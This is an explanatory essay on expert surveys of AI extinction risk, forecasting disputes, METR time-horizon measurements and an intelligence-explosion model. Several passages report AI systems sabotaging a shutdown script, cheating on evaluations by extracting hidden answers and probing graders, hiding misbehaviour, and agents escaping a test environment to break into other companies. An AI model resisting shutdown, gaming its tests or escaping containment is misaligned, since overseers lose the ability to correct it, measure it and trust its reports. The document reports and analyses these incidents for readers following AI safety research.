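Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required participants to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most participants had done a careful risk analysis before giving a number.

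The complaint about assumptions applies to only some of the questions. None of the three extinction questions required participants to assume that anyone would build such a machine. A separate question did, and participants answered it by dividing 100% among five outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was also 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first extinction question. If the assumption had been inflating the figures, the mean should have been higher on the question that included it.

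That comparison supports Dietterich's broader point, though. Participants gave extinction less weight when it was one example in a list that included good outcomes than when the whole question was about it. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues thought that AI researchers' training might protect them from such a large effect, but did not test this.

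Grace replied in *Scientific American* that it was important to know whether most AI researchers thought existential risk was a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. This is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't answer the complaint about careful risk analysis. In their paper, Grace and her co-authors are more cautious than the headlines. They write that the participants are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting, and that nobody should treat their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

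Other critics questioned the survey's funding and sample. Open Philanthropy, which funded it, has ties to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on AI's existential risks. Grace said that criticism of her group for being effective altruists was "probably hard to head off". In response to the charge of bias, she pointed out that she had written about the counterarguments to the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. Margaret Mitchell suspected that busy senior people ignored the invitation, as she had, leaving a more junior sample. Grace and her co-authors had kept the invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views. They looked for signs that the participants were unrepresentative and found none large enough to change the results much. The 15% response rate is normal for a large expert survey, but the views of those who didn't respond are unknown.

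### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organization invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses (10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. On the first extinction question, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives the same median and a rounded mean.

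The small rise in the mean is a better measure of how much opinion moved than the doubling of the median, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of participants, depending on the question, had already answered at least 10%. Once that share passes half, the median jumps straight from 5% to 10%. The lower response rate could account for some of the rise in the mean. The survey also probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, whose researchers now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts samples.

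Participants remained divided over the pace of AI development. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share wanting a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. While 83% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. This is consistent with a median estimate of a 10% chance of disaster, because someone can hold that estimate and still spend more time worrying about problems that have already arrived.

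### What 111 experts knew

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers at a fellowship where he was working. He received 111 responses, about two-thirds from academics and 16% from people in industry. Roughly ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship.

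The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an agent expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. On average, the sample fell between these views, with 77% agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreeing that people generally overstate them. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, perhaps because they thought the risks deserved study but the public discussion exaggerated them.

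Field also asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from safety research. Forty-seven percent knew the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI pursue what people want, fairly well or better. Only 21% were as familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had "heard of" this idea, but his table shows that 37% knew at least a little about it.

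Respondents who knew these ideas were less likely to dismiss the danger. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. But worried people may also read more about safety, and his sample included safety researchers he had recruited who were already both worried and familiar with the terms. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Some of the best-informed skeptics have also argued about these ideas in public for years.

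The AI Impacts data show a similar pattern and should be read with similar care. Participants who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think more about the subject because they are already worried. Their paper also reports a more striking difference, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. This conflicts with another of their tables, which puts the median for both groups at 5%.

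Field then tested whether arguments could change experts' views. He gave each respondent one of four texts: an essay by Russell on machines that pursue the wrong goal, the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning about several technologies, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary *Wired* article about preventing misuse. Respondents found Russell's essay the most plausible. Their views shifted slightly toward concern, but none of the texts produced a statistically significant change. One respondent dismissed the reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

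Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. He also measured agreement with statements and did not ask for probabilities before and after. But in Hou's experiment on the public, one packet of articles shifted opinions substantially. This difference would be expected if most experts had heard the arguments before or held firmer views to begin with.

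### Goals that nobody chose

Famous researchers disagree most about the control premise. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks. In 2023 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI below 1%. He also doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, but his argument about control does not depend on that claim about capability.

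LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out that argument in a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because humans have both. Evolution gave social animals a drive to survive and compete for rank, since ancestors without it left fewer descendants. Machines have no such history, so in LeCun's view they will seek power only if somebody builds that drive into them. He expects engineers to build safeguards into machines' objectives and to improve those safeguards with experience, as they have with other dangerous technologies.

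This is a good answer to films about resentful robots but a weaker one to Hinton and Bengio, whose argument about subgoals does not rely on an inherited instinct. Russell had put a similar argument to LeCun in a public exchange in 2019. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, he argued, has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun replied that this reason disappears once the coffee arrives, and that an engineer would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

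After that exchange, the dispute is mostly about whether engineers can install safeguards that work. LeCun imagines them writing a machine's objectives and correcting mistakes as they appear. Bengio and colleagues reply in effect that nobody writes the goals of a modern neural network. Developers reward certain behavior, training adjusts the network, and nobody can yet inspect it to see what goals it has learned. If a mistake appears only when the system is powerful enough to resist correction, developers may not get another chance to fix it.

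Ordinary researchers are divided too. In Field's survey, 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 35% thought people could always turn it off. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance. After reading a summary of Russell's argument, 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in AI, and 57% thought it harder than other problems, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

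Hinton and Bengio's position would be stronger if systems resisted shutdown without anyone asking them to, did so more often as they became more capable, and kept doing so after developers had trained them to stop. It would then be hard to maintain that only deliberate design could produce such behavior. LeCun's position would be stronger if capable systems worked for long periods on open-ended tasks and had real opportunities to avoid correction but did not take them. It would gain even more support if a safeguard developed on weaker systems continued to work on stronger ones.

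Experiments so far give each side some support. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs so that it could finish a set of math problems. This suggests that training a system to complete tasks can produce resistance nobody intended. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged the script in only 7 of 100 runs. A plain instruction thus removed most of the resistance, as LeCun might expect, though a 7% failure rate would be alarming in a machine that could do serious damage. SMARTmania reports that, according to investigators, some 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly to learn how a test was scoring them and game it. This fits the first result and resembles the pursuit of a literal target described in the *Science* paper, but the investigators' account does not point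 to a desire to survive or dominate.

Good behavior in tests is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues warn that an advanced system might behave well because it has recognized the test. If so, passing a test is weak evidence of safety, but a critic can fairly object that no test result could then disprove the theory. Methods for inspecting what a network has learned would help settle this, because they would not depend on the system's behavior. Until those methods are reliable, the best evidence for LeCun's view would have to come from long records of real use.

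### Whether experts changed their minds

The AI Impacts surveys also offer the best test of how the 2023 warnings affected expert opinion. ChatGPT, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the Statement all came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, yet the medians on both repeated extinction questions stayed the same. The 2022 samples were small, but a rough calculation from the published spread of answers suggests that the mean answer to the first question fell by at most three percentage points or rose by at most four. On the broader question about good and bad outcomes, which had larger samples, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers did not become more afraid of powerful AI over these fourteen months, even though they brought forward their forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task.

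Experts had lost some of their optimism before the warnings. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the 2016 survey, in which the median participant gave a 20% chance to an "extremely good" outcome. By 2023 the median was 10% among academics and about 13% in industry. The medians on this question had barely moved since 2022, so most of the fall must have come earlier. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023.

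The higher figures of December 2024 could reflect a delayed effect of the warnings, but models had also improved a great deal by then and the sample had changed. The survey cannot separate these causes. It is easier to trace why individuals changed their minds. Judea Pearl credited Russell's book, but Hinton credited the behavior of language models, and his change of mind led to his own warning.

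For AI researchers as a group, the warnings of 2023 mostly made existing views visible. Many already thought there was a small but serious chance of disaster, but few outsiders knew it until famous colleagues said so. It is less clear that the warnings made this concern respectable within the field, as the Center for AI Safety and Max Tegmark had hoped. In October 2023, 55% of the participants whom Grace and colleagues asked still attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. AI Impacts did not ask researchers before and after the Statement how many of their colleagues they believed were worried, so its surveys do not show whether the Statement created the common knowledge its organizers wanted.

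## Claims that progress is faster than expected, and the critics' answers

In December 2024, the month he received a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. He had previously put the chance at 10%. He also said AI was advancing much faster than he had expected, which made it sound as if he had raised his estimate because of the faster progress.

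The conversation was less clear than that. The blog post *AI vs hoomans🍌* (2024) reproduces the exchange, in which the presenter asked whether Hinton had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he answered. It was Sajid Javid, a former British finance minister and the program's guest editor, who remarked that he was going up. "If anything," Hinton replied, explaining that people had never dealt with anything more intelligent than themselves. That is a reason to worry about control, but it was just as true when his figure was 10%. The figures also may not be comparable, since the earlier one was for a catastrophic outcome, not specifically extinction.

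Checking a claim that progress is faster than expected requires knowing who made the earlier forecast, what it covered and whether anyone recorded it at the time. Hinton was talking about his own expectations, and he had already shortened his forecast in March 2023. In a 2025 CBS interview reported by Fortune, he again said that AI had developed faster than he expected, and that AI with humanlike abilities could arrive in ten years or less. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that AI would catch up with Albert Einstein "maybe not in the next few years" but over the next 20. Hinton was evidently surprised, but his remarks are about different milestones and do not show how far his forecast moved after 2023.

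### Speed and danger

The speed of progress mainly affects the timing premise. Suppose researchers need ten years to learn how to control a very capable system. They have five years to spare if such a system is fifteen years away, but are three years short if it is seven years away. Speed alone does not show that such systems would be hard to control or would do great harm.

In November 2026, staff at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. They nevertheless thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A reader can accept that AI research has sped up a great deal and still think current systems are not very dangerous.

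### How the forecasts have fared

The most quoted measure of the pace of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives each model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) corrects the common misreading that the horizon is how long a model can run unattended.

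*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), whose co-authors include Hinton and Bengio, reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. Small differences in the doubling time greatly change the projected horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By June 2028, the horizon would reach about five weeks of full-time work if it doubled every seven months from there, about nine months of work if it doubled every four months, and nearly four years of work if it doubled every three months.

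Checking whether AI has progressed faster than expected requires a record of what people expected, and the Forecasting Research Institute has one of the few good ones. In 2022, before ChatGPT, it asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record on other questions, to predict scores on several tests of AI. Both groups underestimated progress. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

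People who write tests for AI have had similar trouble. In November 2023 researchers released GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4 scored 39% on it, and specialists in the relevant field scored about 65%. Ten months later OpenAI reported that its o1 model had beaten specialists on a subset of the questions. These results are good evidence that AI passed particular tests early, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI that does well on such tests does not always make people more productive at work.

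Other forecasts moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Kokotajlo now directs the AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes revised forecasts. The table lists Kokotajlo's own forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
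|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median of 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that could replace all human AI researchers | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI that could replace all human AI researchers | Likely during 2027 |

The AI Futures Project did push back its forecast in December 2025, when its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Kokotajlo also wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, which led in January 2026 to headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system also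 moved during 2025, from about 2031 to about 2033.

However, the press exaggerated Kokotajlo's change of mind. The year 2027 had been his single most likely date, not his median, and according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, several newspapers compared it with his new median. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the scenario, had written in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers should think of the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Progress could therefore be slower than in *AI 2027* and still match what its authors expected.

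Three months later, the same forecasters wrote in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that progress had instead been faster than they expected, and they shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described their August forecasts as only slightly earlier, and those forecasts left them unprepared for November.

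On November 5 METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. In December they had moved their forecasts later, partly because they expected less help from AI before full automation. METR's estimate contradicted that assumption.

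This is the clearest recorded case of progress beating a forecast, because the prediction was specific, recent and made by people already known for expecting rapid progress. But the evidence that surprised them is much less solid than the forecast. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, according to a notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a "roadmap", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

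The evidence that METR could publish supports a wide range of estimates. METR relied largely on an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests, and found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were 1.3. If AI were responsible for 80% of an increase that small, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.24, not 1.7, which would be much less surprising.

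Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure is hard to interpret given that the company's models were improving only twice as fast. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, objecting to its small sample and its framing and noting that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

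Some observers had expected a result like METR's. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he was mainly surprised at how many people were surprised, because the companies had been describing a similar pace for months. By contrast, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Part of the gap may come from what outsiders were told. Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report.

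In November 2026, forecasts still varied widely. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, thought there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes that as an outlier even among people who fear an AI takeover. Most of them thought extreme risks were more likely a few years away. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a possibility.

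### One model, three time horizons

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the measured pace of AI progress can depend on a scoring rule. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it hid code in its practice submissions to find out what the final test would check.

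To calculate a time horizon, METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Because Sol cheated on some of the longest and most informative tasks, the marks for those attempts largely determined where the curve crossed. METR (2026) tried three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
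|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, a difference that large would take about a year and a half of progress. The interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two days' work to more than five years'. A journalist could use the first row to report that Sol had fallen behind Anthropic's best model, or the last row to report an enormous leap.

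None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating attempts as failures can understate its ability. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the model did not do, and leaving them out discards most of the evidence about long tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

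Sol's cheating, which spoiled this measurement of speed, is also evidence about how well developers can control their models. Sol broke the rules of its tasks and sometimes concealed its misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents, but warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to hide them better.

### The critics' answers

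Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, objects to METR's 50% standard. A bookkeeper who got half the accounts wrong would lose the job. The standard also greatly affects the result. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only 1 hour and 10 minutes at 80%.

Marcus's objection is a good one against anyone who reads a 12-hour horizon as the ability to replace a person for 12 hours. It is weaker against claims about the trend, because the 80% horizon has also grown exponentially, from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours in early 2026. How much reliability matters also depends on the use. If attempts are independent and the results are easy to check, a model that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in four tries about 94% of the time. Hackers can often keep trying until an attempt works, but hospitals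 cannot treat patients that way. The objection therefore weakens forecasts about jobs more than warnings about misuse.

Marcus also answers excitement about new models by pointing out that they often stay on the existing trend. In its evaluation, METR itself called an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, "on-trend" at a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. This answer works against people who treat every release as a shock, but the trend itself has become steeper. With a doubling every seven months, the horizon roughly triples in a year, and with a doubling every three months it grows sixteenfold. A model on the newer trend can therefore still be far ahead of predictions based on the older one.

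The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI made a single large jump and then continued at its old pace, which can look like acceleration if the trend line starts just before the jump. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he accepts that Anthropic has sped up but thinks much of the change came from catching up with its rivals. METR's lower figure for all developers gives his view some support. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Zvi*, replied that a single jump could plausibly explain the trend in Anthropic's public models, but not the trend once METR added the unreleased ones.

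The combined revenue of AI companies can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Because Anthropic was growing faster, its share of the total rose, which raised the combined growth rate.

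The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. Both could be right, because companies also spend money on staff, data and the many small experiments that precede a training run. Outsiders can't determine the cause while Anthropic withholds the relevant data.

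Naam has more recently argued that benchmarks, the standardized tests used to compare models, greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He used figures OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear and impossible tasks. A common method for estimating time horizons from benchmark scores gives a result 33 times the OpenAI figure.

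Part of that gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, while a specialist who knows the code well may be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied at OpenAI, roughly a threefold gap would remain. Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or less than two years of progress at the benchmark trend's pace, so it would delay powerful AI without ruling it out.

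Naam replies that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure for real work rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. This is his strongest evidence, but it covers only a few months, and employees may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. If OpenAI recorded results on a fixed set of real tasks for a year or more, it would be much easier to tell who is right.

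The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a sudden advance in a laboratory does not mean a sudden change in society. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish advances in AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting organizations to use them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. A hospital or bank that adopts AI also has to satisfy regulators and answer for mistakes.

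The argument that AI adoption will be slow has held up well for most of the economy but poorly inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. These are Anthropic's own figures, but they suggest that the companies building AI adopt it very quickly. If AI can speed up its own development, slow adoption elsewhere will not stop it from doing so. Slow adoption also offers little protection against criminals, who can use a new model without an organization's approval. It does limit how much power AI systems gain through ordinary use, so it is most relevant to fears that people will gradually hand over control.

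Yann LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. He argues that models trained mainly on text lack the understanding of the physical world that children get from seeing and touching things. He has also argued that errors add up when a model produces a long answer word by word. If each word has a 1% chance of being wrong and the model cannot recover from a mistake, a 100-word answer has about a 37% chance of having no errors, and a 500-word answer has less than a 1% chance.

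The calculation is correct, but newer models often notice a mistake and fix it. A programming model can run its code, read the error message and try again, so the growth of time horizons is evidence against the strong form of this argument. LeCun also went too far with one example. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year chatbots could explain this correctly.

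LeCun's general claim remains open, because success at programming does not show that language models can learn to do everything people do. Chan and colleagues raise a similar doubt about data, since AI can practice on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers quickly, whereas feedback in biology is slower and more expensive. But even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence, he may be wrong about how much effect language models can have, because a system that never learned to fold laundry could still automate AI research.

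### The feedback argument

Alan Chan and his 21 co-authors ask what would happen if AI took over the research that improves it, a modern version of Good's argument about machines that design better machines. The co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, Eric Horvitz and Andrew Barto. Chan and his co-authors define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They do not claim that one has started or estimate how likely one is.

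They describe a loop in which better AI does more research work, which amounts to a larger research staff, and that staff produces better AI. They estimate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least several million people. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

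The paper represents this balance with a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for the increasing difficulty, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. In the paper's model, *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labor:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ reflects how much extra labor helps, β reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find, and *r* is λ divided by β. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(λ−β). Chan and colleagues use estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, taken from historical data. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 3.4 and the third about 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times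 as fast as at the start.

The same model gives the opposite result if *r* is slightly lower. If *r* were 0.8 and β stayed the same, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last. The historical data cannot rule this out. The central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of them the 90% credible interval extended well below 1. Chan and colleagues also point out that computing power grew quickly during the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from that growth. That would make the estimates of *r* too high, though other omissions could make them too low.

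The calculation also assumes full automation and ignores shortages of data and computing power. The paper treats these as real obstacles. It cites work finding that better software alone cannot cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and it says that nobody knows whether they must. Training runs can also take three months or more. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such delays matter because the most extreme form of growth, in which progress would become infinite at a finite date, can happen only if the time needed to go around the loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. His result still allows growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which could be too fast for governments to keep up with.

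Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and others, *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, as evidence of how close the loop is. Cunningham's group studied when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labor, training computers or other outside inputs. This is a less demanding condition than an intelligence explosion, which also requires the acceleration to be dramatic. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the threshold, but newer systems were probably approaching it.

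METR's November findings are consistent with that picture but don't confirm it. A company can develop models twice as fast with AI's help while still depending on more staff and more computers every year. METR's staff saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted their analysis of bottlenecks, so other researchers cannot check it.

Chan and colleagues also explain how speed could make control harder. People who no longer do the research may miss problems and lose the expertise to fix them, and a flawed AI system could pass its faults on to its successors. Defenses may lag behind threats. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture and deliver every dose of vaccine. The paper also gives reasons for hope, including that AI could accelerate safety research. On its account,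 fast progress makes loss of control more likely, but the argument still relies on the premise that the systems might have harmful goals.

In 2023, Hinton and Bengio asked the public to take the risk of extinction seriously. In this paper, they and their co-authors mention extinction once, as the extreme end of a range of outcomes. They mainly want governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI is doing, and to prepare ways to slow or constrain it. Such reports would also help the critics, since much of the disagreement between Naam and METR is about data that only the companies have. Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development in the same month the paper appeared.

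### The forecasters' record

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein in September 2026 that the record of people who predict doom was "literally horrible". *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) also reports his complaint that Hinton's 10% estimate was not based on science or research. Nvidia earns most of its money selling chips for AI, so Huang has an obvious financial interest in the debate. But Hinton had largely conceded that his figure lacked such a basis a month earlier, when he told CNN that estimates like his were a "wild guess".

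Huang's favorite example of a failed prediction is Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than they were at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and have trouble hiring enough of them. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about analyzing images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That reading is generous, since he had advised people to stop training radiologists, who also talk to patients and other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. Hinton predicted the future of a profession from one of its tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption explains well why that prediction failed.

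Hinton's mistake is a good reason to distrust his dates but a weaker reason to expect slow progress. In 2016 he expected too much too soon from AI in hospitals, and a few years later language models improved much sooner than he had thought possible. His errors in both directions make his forecasts unreliable, but they do not show that progress will be slower than he expects. Despite their excellent records on other subjects, the superforecasters gave the mathematics result of 2025 only a 2.3% chance.

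The skeptics' least accurate predictions have generally been those that named something language models would never do, as LeCun's example of the table shows. Their predictions about the gap between test scores and useful work have been much more accurate. Radiologists kept their jobs, models that can finish a 12-hour test task still fail at some short everyday ones, and OpenAI's own figures for real work are far below the benchmark trend. METR's report casts more doubt on Naam's claim that there is no AI-driven acceleration beyond a one-time jump, though the redactions make the claim impossible to reject.

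## Warnings from inside AI companies in the second half of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hinton and Bengio's arguments in 2023 were mostly about machines that did not exist yet, but people who gave warnings after July 2026 could point to something that had happened. Many of them worked for the companies involved.

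### The employees' letter

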